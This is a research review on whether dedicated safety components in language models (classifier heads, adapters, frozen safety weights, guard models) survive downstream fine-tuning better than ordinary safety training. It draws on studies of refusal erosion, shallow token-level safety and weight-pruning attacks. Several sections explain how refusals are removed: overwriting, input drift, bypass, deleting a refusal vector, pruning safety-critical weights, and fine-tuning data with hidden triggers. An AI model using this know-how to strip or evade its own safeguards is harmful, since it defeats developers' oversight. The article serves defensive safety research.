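# Do Separate Safety Components Survive Fine-Tuning Better than Safety Training Spread Through a Model?

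## What it means to separate safety from the rest of a model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Developers usually make a model safe by training it further until it refuses, for example, to explain how to build a bomb. This is diffuse safety training. It adjusts the model's ordinary weights, which also carry grammar, arithmetic and everything else, and reserves no part of the network for safety. The alternative is a separate safety component, meaning parameters, a classifier head, a token, an adapter or an expert assigned to detect harm or enforce safe behaviour.

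Companies commonly fine-tune developers' models on their own data, and this often weakens the models' safety behaviour even when the data is harmless. A safety component with its own weights might avoid this damage. Whether it does depends on what is separate, and people use "separate" to mean several different things.

### How a model becomes safe

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. A pretrained model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the training that follows into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning shows the model requests paired with good answers and raises the probability of each token in those answers. For safety, the requests are harmful and the answers are refusals or safe alternatives. Preference training compares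 two whole responses to the same request and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse, so the model also gets examples of what to avoid. One common form, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model directly on such pairs. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, usually comes last and mainly improves capability.

In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that later training had a large effect on the safety of Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate versions. On SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests, a judge model labelled 39.0% of the base model's final answers unsafe. That rate fell to 3.0% after supervised training, rose after preference training, and fell again to 3.9% after reinforcement learning.

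Safety examples are mixed with many others in this training. The Olmo 3 recipe, which *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces, has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. Of these, 10,957 examples and 2,203 pairs come from CoCoNot, a safety dataset, while the chat and mathematics datasets are much larger. All of this data updates the same weights, and the procedure doesn't set any of them aside for safety.

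### Fine-tuning, LoRA and hidden states

Downstream fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. Full fine-tuning updates every parameter. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. A layer of the network multiplies its input x by a matrix W. LoRA leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

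W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with the rank r much smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA about 131,000. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. After training, the user can add BA to W, and can later subtract it to recover the original W.

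Freezing a model's weights does not guarantee that its behaviour stays the same. When a LoRA adapter is added to a layer with frozen weights W, the layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + BAx, where A and B are the adapter's trained matrices. W is unchanged, but the output can be quite different, including for a harmful request the model used to refuse.

As text passes through the network, each layer computes a vector for every token. This vector is the token's hidden state at that layer. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that reads hidden states. For a hidden state h it computes

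s = σ(w·h + b)

where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant and the function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A developer fits w and b on labelled examples and treats s as an estimate of how likely the text is to be harmful.

### Storage, reading and enforcement

"Separate" can refer to how safety is stored, how a safety judgement is read, or how that judgement is enforced. Storage concerns which parameters carry the safe behaviour. Reading is the point where the judgement "this is harmful" becomes available as a number or a label. Enforcement is whatever turns that judgement into a refusal or a blocked answer. A design can separate one of these while leaving another mixed in with the rest of the model.

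| Form | Storage | Reading | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuse safety training | All the ordinary weights | No explicit reading | The model's own refusal |
| Frozen safety parameters | A chosen subset of the ordinary weights, held fixed | No explicit reading | The model's own refusal |
| Classification token: a special token added to the text so that its hidden state can serve as a safety judgement | The token's own vector, plus the ordinary weights that process it | The hidden state at that token | The text the model writes next, or code that stops it |
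| Classifier head, such as a probe | The head, plus the ordinary weights that produce its input | A hidden state at a chosen layer | Code that blocks or replaces the answer |
| Safety adapter, such as a LoRA product BA trained only on safety data | The adapter | No explicit reading | The model's own refusal, which the adapter makes more likely |
| Safety expert: one of several parallel sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, where a router chooses which of them process each token | The expert | The router's choice | The expert's contribution to the output |
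| Guard model: a second model that classifies the first one's inputs or outputs | The second model | The text itself | Code that blocks the request or answer |

Only the guard model is separate in all three ways. A classifier head has separate weights, but it works only while the rest of the network keeps producing the kind of hidden states the head was trained on. Frozen parameters are separate only in storage.

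Commercial services often place enforcement outside the model. Microsoft describes a filter on its Azure OpenAI service that blocks a request when either the prompt or the model's output exceeds a severity threshold. Customers can configure the filter's policies. OpenAI may delay its response to a suspect user while it runs extra checks, and it shows no text if a check fails. Fine-tuning the model does not change this code.

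### Four ways a component can fail

An invented example shows the difference between the failures. A developer adds a safety head to a chat model with 32 layers. The head reads the hidden state after layer 20, which here has only two numbers, and computes s with w = (2, −1) and b = −1. It then multiplies a fixed "refusal vector" by s and adds the result to the hidden state. The remaining layers produce a refusal when s is above 0.5. A request for help with forging a prescription gives h = (1.5, 0.5), so s = 0.82 and the model refuses. A question about a pharmacy's opening hours gives h = (0.3, 0.8), so s = 0.23 and the model answers. A pharmacy chain then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 harmless customer-service dialogues, each ending in a full answer.

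Overwriting happens if the fine-tuning updates the head's own weights. Adding any amount of the refusal vector makes a full answer less likely, so training lowers the scores. If w ends up at (0.5, −1), the forgery request now scores 0.32, and the model helps with it.

Freezing the head prevents this, but layers 1 to 20 still change, and the hidden states change with them. This change in the head's input is called input drift. If the forgery request now produces h = (0.9, 1.1), the same head gives it 0.43 and the model helps again. Like full fine-tuning, LoRA can cause input drift, because the adapted layers compute the head's input. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes work that found such a shift in the hidden states of safety data after users fine-tuned a model.

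If the developer also freezes the first 20 layers, the forgery request scores exactly 0.82 however long the fine-tuning lasts. But layers 21 to 32 can still change. Harmless requests carry a small amount of the refusal vector, and training can teach these layers to cancel it. The layers may then also cancel the larger amount in the forgery request, resulting in bypass, where the model answers the request even though the head has flagged it correctly.

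Someone with the model's files can remove the refusal vector without any training, by deleting the line of code that adds it or by setting the vector to zero.

A study showing that a component's weights came through fine-tuning unchanged has therefore dealt with overwriting and nothing else.

### Who does the fine-tuning, and with what access

The pharmacy chain is a customer with harmless data, and Airbnb is a real example of one. *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost* (Gibson and Elmalaha) describes fine-tuning an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, to screen content for breaches of Airbnb's policy on pricing transparency. Developers like these don't want to remove safety, and they might well agree to keep a safety component or leave some layers frozen. Their fine-tuning can still cause overwriting, input drift or bypass. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues,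 2026) calls this accidental tampering, as opposed to malicious tampering.

A customer who uploads harmful data to a hosted service wants to remove safety, but the company keeps the weights and runs the training. Data alone can be enough to defeat diffuse safety. Stanford HAI reports an experiment in which ten openly harmful examples, costing $0.20, overrode many of a model's guardrails. Providers have since added checks. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes screening the training data, then testing the fine-tuned model before the customer may deploy it, with thresholds that customers cannot change. But *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that a dataset may look innocuous and the resulting model may pass its tests, with the dangerous behaviour appearing only under a trigger known to the attacker. The customer still cannot delete code on the provider's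 servers. A separate component has its best chance against an adversary in this setting, because the provider can freeze it, restore it after training or run it outside the model.

According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning on May 7, 2026 to organisations that had not used it before, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Other companies host fine-tuning of open-weight models and give customers more control. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes Tinker, a service where customers supply their own training loop and loss function for models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A defence that needs an extra safety term in the loss works there only if the customer chooses to include it. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises "custom models you own", which comes close to giving customers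 the weights.

Someone who holds the weights can exploit all four failures, including removal. Hossain and colleagues point out that defences that act during or after fine-tuning assume that someone centrally controls the process, which nobody does for a public model. The relevant property is then tamper resistance, meaning how much data, computation and skill it takes to remove a safeguard by changing the weights. Malicious adapters fall between the categories. Li and colleagues list publishing one among the main forms of access because an innocent user may download and merge it.

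### What the measures capture

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. Researchers use the term even when the request involves no special attack. Refusal rate is the share of requests the model declines. The two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because a model can give a safe answer to a harmful request. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes training that aims for such answers. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) scored the same fine-tuned models both ways and found that models complied with unsafe requests more often than a guard model judged their answers harmful. For the smallest model, the two scores often moved in opposite directions during training.

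A model can achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, which makes it useless. Measuring over-refusal, the share of harmless requests a model declines, reveals this problem. XSTest, a common over-refusal test, has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. Task accuracy, the share of correct answers on the task the model was fine-tuned for, shows whether the fine-tuning worked.

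For a component that outputs a score, researchers often report the AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC can hide damage because it depends only on the order of the scores. For example, a component might give four harmful requests scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four harmless ones scores between 0.1 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.5, it catches every harmful request. If input drift cuts all the scores by 40%, the AUC is still 1, but only one harmful request clears the threshold.

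Even a well-calibrated component does not settle how safe the whole system is. Let d be the share of harmful requests that the component flags, q the chance that a flagged request still gets a harmful answer, and u the same chance for an unflagged one. Then

attack success rate = d·q + (1 − d)·u

With d = 0.95, u = 0.6 and enforcement that never fails (q = 0), the rate is 3%. If fine-tuning causes 40% of flagged requests to bypass enforcement (q = 0.4), the rate rises to 41%, although the component's accuracy hasn't changed. The rate can also fall when the component becomes less accurate. If it flags only 70% of harmful requests (d = 0.7), but enforcement never fails and the underlying model rarely answers such requests (u = 0.05), the rate is 1.5%.

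Real training runs show similar gaps between internal measures and behaviour. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports that, after preference training, a small Brazilian-Portuguese model could tell good answers from bad ones with almost perfect accuracy but refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests when it wrote freely. In *Safety in Batches?* (2026), behaviour improved more than the internal measure did. The study measured a refusal signal in the hidden states for prompts that pack several questions together, on a scale where 0 is typical of harmless prompts and 1 of harmful ones. Preference training raised the signal only from 0.147 to 0.404, yet it cut the attack success rate to zero in the study's tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

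### Conditions for a fair comparison

To show that a separate component lasts longer than diffuse training, an experiment should give both versions the same base model and the same safety data. Otherwise researchers could credit the design for a result that came from a thousand extra refusal examples. The two versions should also start out equally safe. Suppose the diffuse version goes from 3% to 13% attack success and the version with a component goes from 25% to 30%. The diffuse version has lost more safety but is still much safer, so it would be hard to say which kind of safety had lasted better.

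The fine-tuning data, number of steps and settings also have to match, but they often differ between published studies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the set-ups behind two much-cited methods for preserving safety under LoRA and found different layers, ranks, learning rates, training lengths, test questions and judge models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the same difficulty for adversarial fine-tuning. Results also vary with the random seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model several times on the same harmless data, changing only the seed. After four passes through the data, the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. A gap of a few points between two single runs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

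Even after the same number of training steps, a method can look safer just because it learns more slowly. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained a small Llama model on science questions, the safest result from one safety-preserving variant of LoRA had a harmful-answer rate of 6.0%, against 10.8% for ordinary LoRA. Its task accuracy was also lower, at 46.3% against 55.4%. Some of the protection may come from the model learning less during fine-tuning, so task accuracy should be reported with every safety figure.

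An attacker will look for the settings that work best on each model, so comparing models under identical settings is the wrong standard for adversarial attacks. Hossain and colleagues searched for the strongest settings using 40 trials for each pairing of attack and model. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%.

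Finally, the scoring should use the text that the whole system produces, with the same prompts, judge and sampling settings for both versions. It should also use more than one benchmark, because results can differ between them. In tests by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on school mathematics looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful prompts. Someone should also read the outputs. When the same researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice questions, it began to respond to safety prompts with single letters, and the guard model labelled many of these unsafe. The researchers recommend reporting perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a reference language model, alongside any safety score.

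## Why fine-tuning erodes ordinary safety training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that fine-tuning on about a hundred harmful examples could undo a chat model's refusals, and that harmless data also weakened them. The harmless datasets included Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Researchers have since proposed several explanations, which have different implications for a separate safety component.

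### Measurements in newer models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on 100 Alpaca examples, going through them five times. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of harmful requests. When training updated all the weights, Llama's attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4% and Qwen's from 7.3% to 63.6%. The researchers also made versions with extra safety training, which never gave a harmful answer before fine-tuning. Llama's attack success rates, in per cent, were:

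| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| With about 10,000 extra safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |

The version with 256 extra safety examples started out safer than the released model and ended up less safe in every column.

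The full fine-tuning runs overstate the problem because they damaged much more than safety. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, the released Llama fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, at which point nobody would deploy it. The LoRA version is a better guide to what can happen to a customer's working model, because it still scored 65.3% after 5,000 examples yet answered 44.8% of the harmful requests.

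How much safety a model loses depends heavily on the fine-tuning dataset. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised it to only 3.3%. Gemma 1.1 7B stayed below 3% on both datasets, but the researchers trained it with a learning rate a quarter as large. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially reduced safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

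Longer training can also reverse some of the loss. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested four models over five passes through each dataset. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes, then less common. The version of Llama 3.1 8B that was best at mathematics gave harmful answers to 6.9% of requests, compared with 5.1% before fine-tuning. Qwen3 4B's rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. The researchers do not know why safety recovers. A comparison that stops after one or two passes could therefore make diffuse safety training look less durable than it would after five.

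### Safety in the first few tokens

Refusals tend to start with the same few words. Qi and colleagues found that 96.1% of Llama 2 7B Chat's answers to the harmful requests in the HEx-PHI benchmark began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then forced the pretrained Llama 2 model, which has had no safety training, to open its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers dropped from 68.6% to 2.1%. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, and models learn this pattern in pretraining. Safety training can therefore succeed by changing little more than the first few words of an answer.

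To see whether it does, the researchers used the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position in an answer, a model gives every possible next token v a probability. If p(v) comes from the safety-trained model and q(v) from the pretrained one, then

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where the sum runs over all tokens. It is zero when the models agree. The researchers paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers. They gave both models the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the answer, and computed the divergence at token k.

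In a made-up case where a model can only refuse or comply, the safety-trained model might start with a 0.98 probability of refusing and the pretrained model with 0.30, which gives a divergence of 1.09. Twenty tokens into a harmful answer, the probabilities of refusing might be 0.10 and 0.12, and the divergence only 0.002. The measured divergence for Llama 2 and Gemma was likewise high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, which means that once a harmful answer is under way, the safety-trained model continues it much as the pretrained model would.

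The researchers then compared a fine-tuned model with the safety-trained model it came from, this time across answers that the fine-tuned model generated. After training on a small harmful dataset, the two models differed most at the same early positions. Six updates had raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Fine-tuning on harmless data may affect the first tokens of a response because chat models learn to begin helpful answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while a summarisation dataset such as SAMSum goes straight to the summary. The model gives the wrong opening a high probability, so the first tokens produce unusually large gradients, which cause large changes to the weights. Qi and colleagues suggest that these changes also affect the openings of refusals. Consistent with this, attack success rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first ten updates on SAMSum,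 and reached 25.5% after more than 600.

Their attempts to prevent the damage give this idea mixed support, which is stronger for adversarial fine-tuning than for benign fine-tuning. Their new training loss discourages the model from changing its first five output tokens. On SAMSum, it cut attack success from 23.4% to 3.2% with little effect on the summaries. That run also used warm-up, which raises the learning rate gradually over the first ten updates. Warm-up with the ordinary loss gave 3.8%, while the new loss without warm-up gave 23.1%, so smaller early steps explain almost all of the improvement on this dataset. On a dataset of database queries, either change was enough by itself. On harmful data, warm-up alone did not help (attack success was 89.4%), but combining it with the new loss kept attack success to 4.6%.

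In another experiment, Llama 2 was trained to return to a refusal even after a harmful answer had begun. After later fine-tuning on SAMSum, its attack success rate was 2.1%, but fine-tuning on harmful data still raised it to 55.2%. This model had also seen 256 extra safety examples, so the comparison with the original model is not quite fair.

### Does the model still recognise harmful requests?

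Fine-tuning could destroy a model's internal recognition of harm, or it could leave that recognition intact and change how the model acts on it. A classifier head can work only if the recognition survives.

Guo and colleagues argue that the refusal signal from safety training survives fine-tuning. They used a logit lens, which converts the hidden state at each layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last. In a safety-trained Llama model, the scores for refusal words rose through the late layers and overtook those for compliant words. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the refusal scores still rose, so at least some of the signal remained, but the compliance scores rose earlier and went higher.

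Their other evidence that safety knowledge survives fine-tuning is weaker. Forcing the fine-tuned model to begin its responses with "I'm sorry" reduced its attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. But the pretrained Llama 2 model responded to a forced refusal in much the same way, and it had no safety training to preserve. They also copied the final layer's hidden state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, which restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words over compliant ones. The model computes its next-token scores almost directly from that state, so a large effect was close to guaranteed. After the 100-example runs, ten safety examples brought attack success back to zero, which is consistent with surviving safety knowledge but could also mean that refusals are quick to relearn.

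### How training can bend towards sensitive weights

These experiments leave open why training on an unrelated task should reach the weights that matter for safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical answer. They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to safe answers, and safety loss by how far this average falls. They assume that the original model is already optimal by this measure. A very small change in its weights then has no first-order effect, and

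safety loss ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

where Δθ is the change in the weights. F is the Fisher information matrix, which describes how strongly the model's answers to safety prompts respond to a change in each direction. A direction is sensitive if a small step along it changes those answers a lot.

Only a few directions in weight space seem to be very sensitive. If d directions are sensitive in a model with n weights, a random update has about d/n of its squared length in them. With 8 billion weights and 1,000 sensitive directions, that is one part in 8 million. By this estimate, harmless fine-tuning should be safe, and safer still if developers block the sensitive part of each update, as some continual learning methods do.

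But fine-tuning updates are not random, and their direction changes during training. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start, and H the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by

Δθ = −t g + (t²/2) H g + terms of order t³

The first term may avoid the sensitive directions completely while the second does not.

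A model with two weights, x for the task and s for safety, shows how fine-tuning can erode safety even when the first update doesn't affect it. Both weights start at zero, and the fine-tuning loss is −x + xs. The loss initially has a slope of −1 in x and 0 in s, so the first update changes only x, and someone inspecting it would find nothing wrong. But the slope in s equals x, so training starts pushing s down once x is positive. After a short training time t, x is close to t and s is close to −t²/2. A safety loss of 4s² would then be about t⁴.

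Springer and colleagues generalise this with what they call the Alignment Instability Condition, which has three parts:

- The d largest eigenvalues of F, which measure sensitivity along its main directions, are each at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number ε.
- The part of g that lies in the sensitive directions has length at most ε.
- The curvature of the fine-tuning loss pushes the weights into the sensitive directions. In symbols, ‖F^½ P H g‖ ≥ γ, where P keeps only the sensitive part of a vector and γ is a positive number.

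Under these conditions, the movement into sensitive directions, weighted by their sensitivity, is at least about γt²/2. Safety loss is half the square of this movement, so it is at least about γ²t⁴/8. When the loss grows with t⁴, doubling the training time multiplies it by 16. For example, a loss of 0.01 after 50 updates becomes 0.16 after 100 and 2.56 after 200. The loss measures the drop in log-probability, so the typical probability of a safe answer has fallen by about 1% after 50 updates, 15% after 100 and 92% after 200. If the initial gradient had pointed into the sensitive directions, the loss would have grown with t², and doubling the time would have multiplied it by only four.

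The fourth-power law is less secure than the theory's title suggests, because it applies only near the start of training and its published proof has a gap. The proof allows for an error of order t³ in the safety loss. When t is small, t³ is larger than t⁴ (at t = 0.1, they are 0.001 and 0.0001), so the error could cancel the t⁴ growth that the proof is meant to establish. A complete proof would also have to show that the error is smaller than order t³.

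The assumption that the original model is optimal is also unrealistic. Springer and colleagues show that a weaker condition is enough, but it still requires the safety loss to have no first-order term. A model with room for improvement can become safer during fine-tuning, as Qwen3 4B did. The theory also describes smooth gradient descent, while developers usually train in discrete steps with optimisers that rescale the gradient.

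The researchers did not measure how safety loss grows over time, so they did not test the law directly. They write that the curvature term takes too much compute to calculate. Their experiments on Qwen3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B confirmed that sensitivity is concentrated in few directions. They also calculated how much each finished update overlapped with those directions. The overlap mostly separated the more damaging datasets from the less damaging ones after full fine-tuning, but not after LoRA. They conclude that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but Llama's harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.10 after LoRA training on either SAMSum or GSM8K, compared with 1.11 before.

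The timing in Qi and colleagues' experiments is also hard to reconcile with the law. Under a fourth-power law, damage starts slowly and then accelerates, but on SAMSum most of it came in the first ten of more than 600 updates. The slow phase might fit inside those ten updates, though nobody has measured it.

Guo and colleagues' results support part of the theory. The most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the sensitivity for safety, against 27% for science questions. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of one part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold for safety but only 1.2-fold for science. They see this rise as the mechanism of the damage, but it could be a symptom, because they calculate sensitivity from the gradient of a refusal's log-probability. That gradient is small while the model readily refuses and tends to grow once it stops.

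### Similarity between safety data and task data

In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) propose that fine-tuning erodes safety faster when the safety training examples resemble those in the fine-tuning task. Since companies rarely publish their safety data, they built their own chat models from pretrained Llama 2. They measured how similar two examples were by the cosine similarity between their hidden states. For each fine-tuning task, they trained one model on the safety examples most similar to the task data, one on the least similar and one on a random selection.

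With 5,000 safety examples, the 7B model gave harmful answers to 44.7% of requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca if the safety examples came from the similar set, and 39.7% if they came from the dissimilar one. After fine-tuning on SAMSum, the rates were 39.0% and 35.7%. With 1,000 examples, the random set had the highest harmful rate on Alpaca, 56.3%, which the theory does not predict. These rates come from the roughly 330 prompts in HEx-PHI, so each has a sampling error of nearly three points, and the smaller gaps could be chance.

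The largest gap was 10.3 points, for the 13B model on SAMSum (80.3% against 70.0%). But the models trained on similar safety data were already less safe before fine-tuning, at 16.7% against 10.3% on average across the tasks, so much of the gap may have been there from the start. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity. Training on the full set of roughly 7,700 examples lowered the 13B model's rate on SAMSum to 53.3%.

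Guo and colleagues tested a related idea, that the damage comes from examples whose gradients conflict with safety. Choosing low-conflict examples can reduce the damage but does not reliably prevent it. For the Llama version trained with 256 extra safety examples, fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples led to an attack success rate of 83.0%, compared with 54.2% for 100 low-conflict examples. For the version trained on 10,000 safety examples, low-conflict data chosen by a different method led to a higher attack success rate than random data, 70.6% compared with 63.4%.

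### What the explanations predict for a separate component

All of these explanations concern training, so they bear on overwriting, input drift and bypass but not on removal.

If safety depends mainly on the first few tokens of an answer, enforcement should not rely on those tokens. Code that blocks an answer when a classifier head flags the request works whatever word the model would have started with. A safety adapter that makes refusals more likely is more exposed, because fine-tuning puts the most pressure on the tokens the adapter is meant to influence. Freezing the adapter would not stop fine-tuning from bypassing it. A classification token that the model has to write at the start of its answer would be exposed in the same way.

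If the refusal signal survives in the middle layers, as Guo and colleagues suggest, input drift should be mild for heads that read hidden states there, at least after short fine-tuning. However, the logit lens tracks refusal words, and a head may rely on other features, so the head's accuracy after fine-tuning has to be measured separately.

Springer and colleagues' theory predicts that freezing helps only as far as it covers the sensitive directions. In the two-weight example, freezing s keeps the safety loss at zero however long training lasts. In a real network, the sensitive directions include weights in the layers that compute a head's input and those that respond to its output. If these layers stay trainable, drift or bypass can build up slowly and then quickly, so a component that looks intact after 50 updates may not be intact after 500. A guard model avoids this problem because fine-tuning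 the main model cannot change the guard's weights.

If the data-similarity account is right, a component that continues to train with the rest of the model should erode fastest for customers whose data resembles the component's safety examples. A developer could choose less similar examples, but this may make the component less useful. The pharmacy chain, for example, needs the component to recognise dangerous requests about medicines, and the examples that teach this will closely resemble its customers' questions.

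## Freezing the parameters that carry safety

The simplest way for a developer to separate safety from the rest of a model is to find the weights that already carry the safe behaviour and freeze them while a customer fine-tunes the others. This adds no new parts and prevents overwriting, but input drift, bypass and removal remain possible. The method works only if the frozen weights are few enough that the rest can still learn the customer's task, and if changing the rest isn't enough to make the model unsafe. Researchers who tested the idea on the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat, reported results ranging from almost no benefit to almost complete protection.

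### Locating safety in the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) took their method from pruning, which deletes weights that a network can do without. Their safety data were 420 harmful instructions with Llama 2's own refusals. Their utility data came from Alpaca, with the safety-related examples filtered out. For each weight w, they computed the gradient g of the loss with respect to that weight and averaged |w·g| over the examples. This score approximates how much setting the weight to zero would change the loss.

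A weight that scores high on the safety data may not be specific to safety, because refusing a request also depends on grammar and on understanding the request. Suppose one weight scores 0.06 on the safety data and 0.10 on the utility data, while another scores 0.02 and 0.001. The first matters more for refusals, but deleting it would also damage the model's other abilities. When Wei and colleagues deleted the weights with the highest safety scores, the model stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six language and reasoning tests also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. They therefore selected only the weights that ranked high for safety but not for utility. Deleting these weights, fewer than 3% of the model's total, raised the attack success rate close to 100% while accuracy stayed above 0.5.

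A model that can carry out a harmful request already has the knowledge to do so. Li and Kim (2024) therefore argue in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* that safety training only has to teach the model to choose between fulfilling and refusing, and to give a stock refusal. Because this choice is a yes-or-no classification, a small part of the network should be able to handle it.

They looked for that part among whole neurons and channels, which they call units, instead of single weights. The importance of unit j is

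I_j = Var(x_j) · ‖w_j‖²

where x_j is the unit's activation, Var(x_j) is how much the activation varies across a dataset, and w_j is the vector of weights that carries it onward. A unit scores low if its activation hardly changes or if its outgoing weights are small. Li and Kim computed this score on safety data (I_S) and on utility data (I_U), then deleted units in different proportions to see what the model lost. This gave them four kinds of unit, with these shares in Llama 2 7B Chat:

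- Safety-critical units, with the highest I_S − I_U, make up 1.3%.
- Utility-critical units, with the lowest I_S − I_U, make up 13.3%.
- Redundant units, with the lowest I_S + I_U, make up 14.8%.
- Complex units, which contribute to both safety and utility, are the remaining 70.6%.

Deleting the safety-critical units raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84% when the model had no system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the user's request). Average accuracy fell only from 58.3% to 56.9%. But complex units outnumber safety-critical ones by about 54 to 1, and Li and Kim acknowledge that safety does not depend on the safety-critical units alone.

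In 2024, Shen Li, Liuyi Yao and colleagues proposed looking for "safety layers" instead. As Li and Kim describe the method, the researchers compared each layer's outputs for ordinary and malicious requests. They then scaled the signals in different groups of neighbouring layers and observed how often the model refused requests it should have answered. For Llama 2 7B Chat, they recommended freezing layers 6 to 14, which hold about 28.1% of the parameters.

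Experiments show that a model stops refusing when certain weights are deleted. Freezing assumes that the model will keep refusing as long as those weights stay intact, which the experiments do not show. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) similarly argues that localised components support the idea that some refusal behaviour is modular, but do not show that safety as a whole is a filter added to the model. Locating the weights also makes refusals easier to remove, since anyone with the model's files can use the same scores to choose which weights to delete.

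### What happened when researchers froze them

Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on small samples of Alpaca while freezing the weights with the highest safety scores. They tested the model on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common benchmark, and counted an attack as successful if the answer contained none of the usual refusal phrases. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

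| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 91 | 94 |
| 19% | 40 | 91 | 94 |
| 48% | 34 | 91 | 94 |
| 67% | 23 | 85 | 89 |

Freezing clearly helped only when the model was fine-tuned on 10 examples. Even then, with two-thirds of the weights frozen, the model answered 23% of the harmful requests. With 100 examples, freezing the same weights lowered that rate by five percentage points, which could be chance in a test of 100 prompts.

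Li and Kim reported much better results from freezing far less of the model. They froze the safety-critical units and the top 6% of complex units, about 7.5% of the model, and trained on all 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset. On AdvBench, scored by checking for refusal phrases, attack success was 0.19% before fine-tuning, 5.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.96% with the units frozen. On HEx-PHI, scored by a guard model, the rates were 2.4%, 18.4% and 12.1%. When they froze all the complex units as well, so that about 72% of the model stayed fixed, the HEx-PHI rate fell to 7.9%.

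The frozen model seemed to learn as much as the ordinary model. Li and Kim trained it for twice as many epochs, until its training loss was at least as low as the ordinary model's. It scored 47.9% on MMLU, compared with 46.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. However, they froze all the safety-critical and complex units for one epoch before training with only 7.5% of the units frozen. Qi and colleagues found on SAMSum that early updates can do much of the damage, so some of the protection may come from that first epoch.

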